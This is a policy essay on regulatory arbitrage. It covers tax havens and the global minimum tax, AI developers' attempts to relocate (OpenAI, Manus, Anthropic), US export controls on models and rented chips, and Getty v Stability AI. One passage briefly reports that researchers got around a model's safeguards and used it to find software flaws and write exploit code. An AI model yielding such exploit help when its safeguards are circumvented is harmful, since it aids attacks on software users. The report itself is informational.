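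The EU Tax Observatory's *Our Publications* summarizes two papers from June 2025. Aliprandi and colleagues found that French companies' accounting profits are three to four times their taxable income, so estimates depend heavily on which figure researchers use. Laffitte and Montagner found that harmful tax practices have spread beyond the well-known havens, and that most blacklists are too narrow to have much economic effect.

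### Do havens hurt high-tax states?

The global average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, which looks like a race to the bottom. Economists disagree about whether tax havens made it worse.

Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, argue that havens live off other countries' revenue. In their model, havens in effect sell companies the means to conceal income, and the governments that lose revenue spend money on enforcement. Wilson (2014), in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, explains the result with a simple sum. An investment must earn enough before tax to cover

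R = r + T + D

where r is the return investors could get elsewhere, T is the tax the company actually pays and D is the cost of avoiding the rest.

Suppose r is 5%, T is 2% and D is 0.5%, so an investment has to earn 7.5%. The government then raises its tax rate until T reaches 3%. Companies respond by spending more on avoidance, which raises D to, say, 0.9%. The required return rises to 8.9%, an increase of 1.4 points for one extra point of tax. Without havens, the required return would be only 8%, so a factory that would earn 8.5% is not built because of the havens. Each tax increase therefore drives away more investment than it would without havens, and workers bear part of the cost in lower wages. Governments respond by setting lower taxes, and they would be better off if the havens disappeared.

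*In praise of tax havens* (Hong and Smart, 2006) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a government wants to tax local business owners, who can't leave, and pass the money to workers. The government can't tell these owners' companies from multinationals that could invest elsewhere, so it has to tax both at the same rate. Havens solve this problem because only the multinationals can use them.

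The multinational in this model finances a share b of its investment with a loan from its own subsidiary in a haven, and deducts the interest. If t is the tax rate, its investment has to earn

r(1 − bt) / (1 − t)

With r at 5% and a tax rate of 40%, the required return is 8.3% without a haven and 6.7% if the company finances half of the investment through one. With the haven, the government could raise the tax rate to about 57% before the required return got back to 8.3%. It would keep the foreign investment and collect more from local owners, who have no subsidiary in a haven and pay the full 57%.

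In Hong and Smart's basic model, more tax planning always benefits the high-tax country as a whole, although local owners lose if the tax rate is 50% or lower. When they add the cost of lawyers and complicated financing, the best policy limits the use of havens without ending it.

The two models differ mainly in what governments can tax. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, governments can tax wages as well as capital, and there is no separate group of immobile business owners for a higher corporate tax to reach, so profit shifting only makes capital harder to tax. Hong and Smart study a single country facing a haven with a fixed tax rate, whereas Slemrod and Wilson let many countries compete.

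Wilson questions the case for havens because governments that want to tax mobile companies more lightly could write the difference into their own tax laws at less cost. Favoring mobile companies can also intensify tax competition when every country does it. In a model by Mongrain and Wilson, two identical countries that do this collect only five-ninths of the revenue they would raise by treating all companies alike, though the result can reverse if many companies can move very cheaply.

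The evidence from tax rates is mixed. Hong and Smart's model predicts that havens lead to higher official rates, but official rates have fallen. However, Hong and Smart cite studies from the early 2000s that found no decline in the effective tax on new investment in rich countries, because governments had also cut deductions.

Studies of where companies invest give Hong and Smart more support. Desai, Foley and Hines (2006), in *Do Tax Havens Divert Economic Activity?*, concluded that activity in havens increases activity in nearby countries that are not havens. However, growth may lead a company to open both a haven subsidiary and a factory in a nearby non-haven country, without the first causing the second.

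A better test is to close a haven and see what companies do. In 1996 Congress began a ten-year phase-out of a tax credit that had let American companies shift profit to Puerto Rico. In the year before the repeal, the credit was worth $5 billion, more than its users paid in wages there. *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit* (Suárez Serrato, 2020) reports that the affected companies did not switch significantly to other havens. By 2006 they had cut their total investment by about 10% relative to similar companies, moved a larger share of it abroad and reduced their American workforce by about 6.7%.

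This is good evidence that a paper exit can keep real activity in place, and that some of it leaves when the exit closes. It doesn't show that the tax credit was worth its cost, since the government could have spent the recovered revenue on something else. The United States also acted alone, so companies could still invest in countries with lower taxes.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, known as Pillar Two. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, brokered the deal. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains how it works. Each group calculates the tax rate it pays in each country separately. If the rate in one country is below 15%, another tax makes up the difference, and three kinds of government can collect it in turn:

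1. The country where the group reports the profit has the first claim, if it has passed a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it has not, the parent company's home country can collect.
3. If the home country does not act either, other countries where the group operates can collect.

In the earlier example, the haven taxes $350 million of profit at 5%. That is ten percentage points below the 15% minimum, so the group owes a further $35 million. The real rules exempt some profit in proportion to local payroll and physical assets, but a subsidiary with almost no staff has little of either. The group still saves $35 million, down from $70 million, because the minimum is lower than the home state's 25% rate.

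Earlier efforts against havens often needed the haven's cooperation, such as handing over account information, but the top-up works without its consent. If the haven keeps its 5% rate, the company still pays 15%, and the extra $35 million goes to a foreign treasury. The haven can no longer attract profit by taxing below the minimum, so it might as well collect the money itself.

According to Bruegel, 46 jurisdictions had introduced domestic top-up taxes by January 2026, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that higher taxes would drive multinationals away. Speck asks whether this means the tax is working or whether havens will compete through tax incentives and lighter regulation.

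### The exemption for American groups

The United States objected to the third step, under which foreign governments could tax American groups on profits they made elsewhere. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. A draft bill in Congress would then have imposed heavy taxes on the American income of investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies. France and Germany gave way in June, and Congress dropped the proposal. An American company could not have escaped the top-up by moving profit to another haven, but its government could use voice, backed by the size of the American market, to change the rule.

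On January 5, 2026, the OECD announced that the 147 members of its tax forum had agreed to a "side-by-side" system. It exempts groups with an American parent from the second and third steps, on the grounds that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). The exemption covers financial years starting from January 2026, and RSM notes that only the United States qualified when the OECD announced it.

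The American minimum tax rate is 14%, only a point below the 15% in the original rules, but the tax is weaker than this small gap implies because it applies to a group's average rate across all foreign countries. Suppose an American group earns $350 million in a haven that taxes it at 5% and another $350 million in a country that taxes it at 25%. Its average rate is 15%, so it owes no American top-up. Under the original rules it would have owed $35 million on the haven profit.

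The first step still applies to American groups. Hoekstra (2026), answering for the European Commission, confirmed that they remain subject to the domestic top-up taxes of EU countries. An American group in a haven with such a tax therefore pays 15% there. In a haven without one, it may pay only the haven's own rate, so taxing American groups at 15% again depends on the haven's consent. But a haven that dropped its top-up tax to attract them would lose revenue from other multinationals, which would still owe the tax, but to other countries.

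Other countries lose revenue they had counted on. American multinationals often hold subsidiaries through British companies, and Britain could previously have charged a top-up tax on those subsidiaries' low-taxed profits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal*. A European Parliament committee's draft report complained that the revised agreement puts European companies at a disadvantage, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (April 2026).

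The January package also lets countries grant some tax breaks linked to payroll or physical assets without triggering a top-up tax. Countries may then compete less for profits booked on paper and more for factories and laboratories. The OECD has promised a review by 2029 that could change the American exemption, according to Skadden (2026).

### What a paper move can do for an AI developer

Companies already transfer algorithms to tax havens, and an AI developer could assign a model's weights to a subsidiary in Bermuda in the same way. The transfer would change who owns the weights and where the income is reported, but the engineers would still work in San Francisco, the chips would stay in the same data center and people in Paris would still use the model. Because the move avoids only rules that depend on legal residence, the developer would escape a rule that applied only to companies incorporated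 in California, but not California's rules for activities carried out in the state or Europe's rules for access to its market.

Lawmakers can create that weakness by accident if they define the regulated company too narrowly. If a law with New York's $500 million revenue threshold counted each company separately, a developer with $750 million in revenue could split it among five subsidiaries so that each fell below the threshold. The minimum tax avoids this problem by treating a multinational as one group.

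Hong and Smart's defense of havens is hard to apply to safety rules. When multinationals avoid part of a tax, the government still collects from local companies and keeps the multinationals' jobs. If large AI developers could avoid a safety rule in the same way, the rule would bind only small developers. The jobs would stay, but the large developers train the most capable models, and the danger from those models would remain.

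A safety standard would also be harder to top up than a tax. Another government can collect $35 million that a haven did not, but it cannot run a missing safety test without access to the model. The experience with Puerto Rico is more directly relevant. When a state stops companies from escaping a rule by moving only on paper, they must either obey it or move real work, and some will move the work.

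## Moving an AI company: threats, offers and states that block departure

An AI company that wants to move its engineers and technology, as well as its legal registration, needs the state it is leaving to allow the move. Since 2025, OpenAI's leaders have reportedly discussed leaving California, the Chinese-founded company Manus has moved from Beijing to Singapore, and two European governments have courted Anthropic. In all three cases, the government that the company left or might have left has kept power over it.

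### OpenAI's talk of leaving California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money from companies such as Microsoft. In 2025 it was reorganizing that arm so that investors could hold equity, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could sue or set conditions. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labor unions was pressing California to enforce its charity law against the plan. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the reorganization. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

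Moving would have been a poor way to escape the review. California's charity law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation. Moving its headquarters to Texas, for example, would not have ended California's authority as long as the nonprofit kept assets in California. It would also have made no difference in Delaware, where Attorney General Kathy Jennings had been reviewing the plan for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California did stand to lose jobs and tax revenue if the company left.

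The review ended with a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company in California. This pledge is the first item in the agreement, so the state evidently cared about it, but it is weak. It is subject to the nonprofit's mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and a later clause requires only 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine such a move, but no clause gives it an explicit veto.

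The safety terms are firmer. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also warn the attorney general of any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Critics still called the deal full of loopholes, and OpenAI did not answer a reporter's questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

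It is hard to tell whether the talk of leaving changed anything. OpenAI made its largest concession in May 2025, months before the Journal's report, when it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The report did not lead the state to give up that concession. Bonta might have demanded more from a company he was sure would stay, but nothing public shows that he would have.

### Manus and the Singapore route

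Manus makes AI agents, which carry out tasks such as research with little human input. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version, and a related company in Singapore later became the official developer. Manus released its agent in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark then led a $75 million investment. In mid-2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal directory Chambers.

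On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus would stop operating in China and stay in Singapore. Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, China's commerce ministry began an assessment in January. On April 27, 2026, the country's main economic planning agency banned the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) described the agency's announcement as a one-line statement. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) called the decision probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

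The Chambers analysis reconstructs how China could claim authority over the sale. Chinese law lets the government review foreign investment in China that a buyer makes "directly or indirectly", including purchases that give the buyer actual control of important technology. The order referred to the Manus "project" and did not mention shares in the Singapore company. That wording let officials treat the research in Beijing, the transfer of staff and the sale to Meta as a single matter that began in China. No Chinese court can review such a decision. The agency published no reasons, so it is unclear how much of a company's history must be in China before this reasoning applies.

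China also had practical leverage apart from its legal theory. It reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertisers in China, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). Meta did not fight the order. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

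Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus from Meta in August, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). When Manus announced its independence on September 1, it acknowledged that some users had to back up and restore their data and lost access for a time. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, and its annualized revenue had reportedly grown from $100 million at the time of its sale to Meta to about $500 million by June, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gave a value about twice what Meta had reportedly paid. Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China and planned to hire there again as well as abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus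 Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

Many Chinese founders had used the same route, which people in the industry call "Singapore-washing". The e-commerce company Shein moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2021, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has a large office there. Semafor's article argues that the route still works and that Manus and Meta mishandled it. Manus left almost immediately after the US Treasury questioned Benchmark's investment, so the move looked like a last-minute escape. Even so, Beijing reportedly approved it. Trouble came when Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta less than six months later. On this view, Beijing tolerates a company that expands through Singapore but not one that hands Chinese technology to an American rival.

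Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, drew the opposite lesson. He told Semafor that founders had assumed a company based in Singapore no longer had to meet China's requirements, and that Manus showed they were wrong. Several Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, were reportedly considering unwinding their overseas structures. The two views are largely compatible, since a founder can still use Singapore to reach foreign customers and investors but can't count on it to end Chinese control over who owns the technology.

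China has since turned this one decision into general rules. Regulations in force since July 1, 2026, extend supervision to the whole life of an overseas investment. Advisers interviewed in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) expected them to slow deals in sensitive fields and change how companies expand, but not to stop them from expanding. On October 16, two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies. According to *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, the controls would cover sales of restricted technology to foreigners, licenses to use it abroad and changes of control that involve foreign owners. A large model's core technology would count as restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten best. New York uses the same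 10²⁶ figure to decide which models its safety law covers.

The proposal would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The proposal would also exempt technology that developers have already made public, for example by releasing a model openly. A Chinese developer could therefore sell its services almost anywhere, though its owners would need permission to sell the company.

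The Manus case is strong evidence that a determined state can reverse a completed exit. It is much weaker evidence about safety rules, because no Chinese safety requirement appears to have prompted the move or the ban. Beijing wanted to keep the technology out of American hands, and a state that can keep a company for that reason won't necessarily use that power to make the company safer.

### The British and Austrian offers

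Anthropic had a reason to leave the United States that differs from the usual worry, which is that developers will move to escape safety rules. It had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Anthropic wanted stricter limits on its product than its host state did, so moving abroad might have protected a safety rule, though one the company had written for itself.

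Britain approached Anthropic in April 2026 and Austria did so in June, but the company kept its headquarters in San Francisco. A government that courts a developer can hope for a new office, a larger research team or the relocation of the whole company, and only relocation would be an exit. For example, Anthropic has opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there while remaining an American company.

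Opening an office abroad does little to protect a developer from its host state. The US government's June 12 order restricting two of Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. A British engineer would have lost access whether they worked in London or San Francisco.

### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reported that the Trump administration had tried and failed to stop the release. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).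 The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

The order banned foreign access to the models but in effect shut them down completely, so some news reports called it a ban on foreign access and others a complete shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* confirms that the company disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, the day after the controls ended.

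The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with a model the order did not cover. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

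Anthropic responded with voice. It complied but publicly disputed the government's reasoning. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but blocks harmless requests more often too. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for official research. Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The order may therefore have improved the safeguards, even though it rested on emergency-style discretion and cut off hundreds of millions of users for almost three weeks.

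### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a developer from leaving to escape American leverage altogether, and probably would. The developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and could hardly do so in secret, since hundreds or thousands of people would have to know.

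Under American export rules, shipping a controlled chip out of the country is an export even if the company still owns it, and the president can tighten those rules without Congress. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. But chips age quickly, so a patient company could leave its old ones behind and install each new generation abroad, where American companies are already helping to build data centers. Redwood argues that Washington could still press chipmakers, which depend on American equipment and software, to cut the company off.

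Washington's willingness to let Nvidia sell chips to China also casts doubt on how strictly it would act to stop an AI company from leaving. Redwood considers the cases different, since chip sales earn money for American companies and the government can restrict them later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. That is a good reason to expect a strong reaction to a sudden departure, but it is less persuasive for a gradual one, in which no single data center abroad looks like an emergency. Redwood expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but it gives no example and found no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing is located.

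Redwood's second premise concerns the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests. The law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects courts to accept that frontier AI outside American control is such a threat, but an American company's decision to leave is not obviously a foreign threat. Courts have also ruled against President Trump's tariffs. Redwood argues that ruling is different because tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a company's departure would be an outright restriction, but the question will remain open until a president tries it.

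According to 9to5Mac, the June order required a license for the "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of Anthropic's models. This gives the government a recent precedent for controlling a model directly, without controlling the chips that run it. It also considerably weakens the critics' earlier objection that export rules did not cover a model's weights and that a developer could therefore send its most valuable asset abroad over the internet.

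The third premise is that AI companies depend on American services. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing for frontier AI, have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Redwood adds that a company under sanctions would lose its American investors and banks, and that nearly all large foreign banks would refuse to serve it in order to protect their own access to the United States. European investors could not easily fill the gap, since American venture funds have far more money to invest.

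A developer could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centers, but the US government could still order the cloud provider to switch off the servers.

People are the hardest asset for a state to keep. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind left to found the French company Mistral, and the United States did not treat their departure as a security problem. If enough engineers did the same, a company's expertise could leave the country even if the company stayed. Redwood doubts that engineers' knowledge alone would be enough to catch up with the companies they had left, since they could not legally take model weights. They would also need new chips and money, so a few departures create foreign competitors more easily than they move a leading developer.

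The last premise is that the US government would be willing to stop a company from leaving. Redwood compares a frontier developer's departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It cites the government's AI plan of July 2025, which called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". It also cites a Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, that required companies to keep at least half their computing in the country. Redwood expects Washington to block moves to allies as well, because Washington has pressed allies before over chip exports to China and sanctions on Iran. Few other destinations have enough money and electricity and are independent of American pressure.

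Anthropic's experience suggests that a government that distrusts a developer may be less willing to let it leave and work for someone else. In June, as Axios observed, the Pentagon was treating the company as too dangerous for the government's own use, while the Commerce Department was treating its models as too dangerous for foreigners.

Redwood's case is convincing for a frontier company that tries to leave quickly and completely, but it doesn't rule out a company shifting its growth abroad over several years while keeping its headquarters where they are.

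### Smaller companies can leave more easily

A young company with few employees and no large data centers can change its legal home at modest cost. Its owners exchange their shares in the old parent company for shares in a new one abroad. One German start-up has moved its parent company out of the United States this way. The government of the country it leaves loses little tax revenue and is unlikely to see the move as a national security threat.

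Being small does not guarantee that a company can leave, however. Manus had only 105 employees when Meta bought it, yet China intervened because it considered the technology important. The export controls that China proposed in October would draw the line by capability, with separate thresholds for models and agents. If other states do the same, the companies free to leave will mostly be those whose products pose the least danger. Relocation would then do less damage to rules on frontier models. But this would do little to protect rules on uses that need no frontier model, such as software that sorts job applications, where small developers matter more.

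### What a threat to leave is worth

The earlier comparison between the yearly cost of compliance, C, and the yearly cost of moving, M, assumed that a developer could move whenever it wished. If the host state may block the move, the developer also has to consider the chance of being allowed to go, q, and the yearly cost of a failed attempt, K, such as legal penalties and lost government contracts. An attempt makes sense only when

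q(C − M) > (1 − q)K

In the earlier invented example, a successful move saved the developer $100 million a year. If a failed attempt would cost $300 million a year, trying is worthwhile only if the developer has a better than 75% chance of being allowed to leave. At a 20% chance, it should expect to lose $220 million a year by trying. A government that knows this can ignore the threat and keep its rule.

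Redwood also concludes that frontier companies can't bargain with the federal government by threatening to relocate. California is in a weaker position because it has no export controls and can't stop a company from moving to Texas, so the threat is credible there and the state may lose jobs and taxes. But moving would gain a company little if California's rules, like New York's, also applied to developers with headquarters elsewhere.

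A developer that can't leave the country can still threaten to build its next data center abroad, delay a product or stop cooperating with voluntary tests. The host state may find these harder to prevent than a change of headquarters. A developer may also be wrong about what its government would do. Manus reportedly had Beijing's approval to move but misjudged whether it could sell itself.

A state that can block a developer's departure can more easily keep a good safety rule, because it need not weaken the rule to make the developer stay. But it can keep a bad rule just as easily, or punish the developer for refusing a dangerous use of its models. A developer that cannot leave has only voice, which has had mixed results for Anthropic. Anthropic won back access to its models in less than three weeks. In its dispute with the Pentagon, a federal court in California found that one designation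 of the company was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, but an appeals court upheld another in September. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

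## Training and serving models from another country

A developer that can't relocate can often still do its computing abroad. It rents chips in a foreign data center, sends its code and training data there over the internet, and downloads the finished model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 40 minutes.

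### Which rules the computing leaves behind

In the table, the developer keeps its legal home in one country and uses a data center in another.

| What moves | Rules it escapes | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| A training run, to a rented cluster abroad | Home rules on work done inside the territory, such as a test before each large training run | Home rules for resident companies, the law of the data center's country, and market-access rules |
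| Access to chips that the developer may not buy | Limits on shipping those chips to the developer | Bans on dealing with named companies, laws against fraud and smuggling, and any license rule for rented chips |
| Finished weights, to a foreign data center that serves users | Home orders that depend on inspecting or seizing the servers | Market-access rules where the users live, and any export control on the model |

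In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a general control on exporting the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and the Commerce Department removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

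### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A company with a Chinese parent needs a license for such chips even in another country, such as Malaysia, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But the same company could rent the chips from a data center that had bought them legally. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had worked on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

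The Chinese magazine Caijing reported in August that renting chips abroad was mostly legal, unless the customer was on an American blacklist, hid behind a shell company or smuggled the chips home. Its article *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* cites data-center professionals who said many Chinese companies had settled on "train abroad, serve at home". Training needs the most powerful chips, while data centers in China can handle the lighter work of answering users.

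How much the leading Chinese models depend on chips in other countries is only partly known. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In July the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. Researchers have also found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but these signs don't show which country the chips were in.

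After Washington restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips in overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. According to a New York Times count relayed by Faisal (2026) in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, companies with Chinese part-owners or customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centers in the region.

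These companies went abroad to get chips, and nothing suggests they were avoiding a safety test. China's rules on generative AI still apply to what they offer the mainland public. But the cases show that a leading developer can train models in another country, as a developer trying to avoid a safety rule would need to do.

### The American rule on rented chips

Chinese companies anticipated the restriction and were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad days before it appeared, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies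 based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center can't import chips for local customers and then rent them to Alibaba. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed, that many would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which New York's safety law starts to apply. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips without a license to train a small model, but not a frontier one. Splitting a training run between several sites doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule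 counts data centers that work together as one. Serving users may be easier to divide, since separate small clusters can each answer some of the requests.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. Similar hardware can also train a language model, so regulators have to check what the rented chips are being used for. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with headquarters in the United States can still get chips without a license for data centers in Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries, subject to monthly reporting. An American developer therefore keeps most of its freedom to train abroad.

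Nvidia reacted quickly to the rule, telling partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, as Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on December 1. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad. Commerce has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion.

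The rule depends on chips leaving the United States, so it does little about a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Carnegie thinks this probably happens too, though Chinese companies seem to prefer third countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat remote use of controlled technology much like an export. It would also settle whether the Commerce Department has authority over rented computing, which is unclear under existing law. The House passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but an earlier version died in the Senate without a vote. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*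 (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a means of verifying their location. Sales records don't reliably show where chips end up. About 22% of Nvidia's revenue is billed to Singapore, but Caijing notes that over 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere. In July the bill looked likely to be added to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. In mid-November lawmakers were still trying to add export controls to the defense bill, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (2026).

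The American response fits the third step of the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, in which a government extends its rule after companies evade it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes the underlying weakness as reliance on a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what the rule is really about. The chip rules used shipment as a proxy for use. Similarly, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union designed missiles that would come down before completing one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better-worded ban twelve years later, in 1979. Extending the chip rules took only four years, but Chinese developers trained several generations of models in that time.

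### Getty Images v Stability AI

A rule can also fail because it depends on where training happened. The photo licensing company Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI in London for using Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. British copyright law restricts copying in Britain. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Stability AI's status as a British company did not bring the copying under British law.

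Getty still had a claim based on importing the model. Under a long-standing British rule, someone who knowingly imports an "infringing copy" can be liable if making it in Britain would have broken copyright law, so a pirate publisher gains little by printing books abroad. Harbottle & Lewis' *Model Behaviour* explains that this rule could have covered Stable Diffusion even though it was trained elsewhere.

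On November 4, 2025, the High Court rejected the claim. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model could count as an article even though it is not a physical object, but she found that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). The weights hold patterns learned from the pictures, and in her view it made no difference that the developer had copied the pictures to produce them. The law against importing infringing copies, such as pirated books, therefore did not apply to the model.

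Getty did win on a few images in which the model had reproduced its watermarks. Those were trademark claims about the model's output, so it did not matter where the model was trained.

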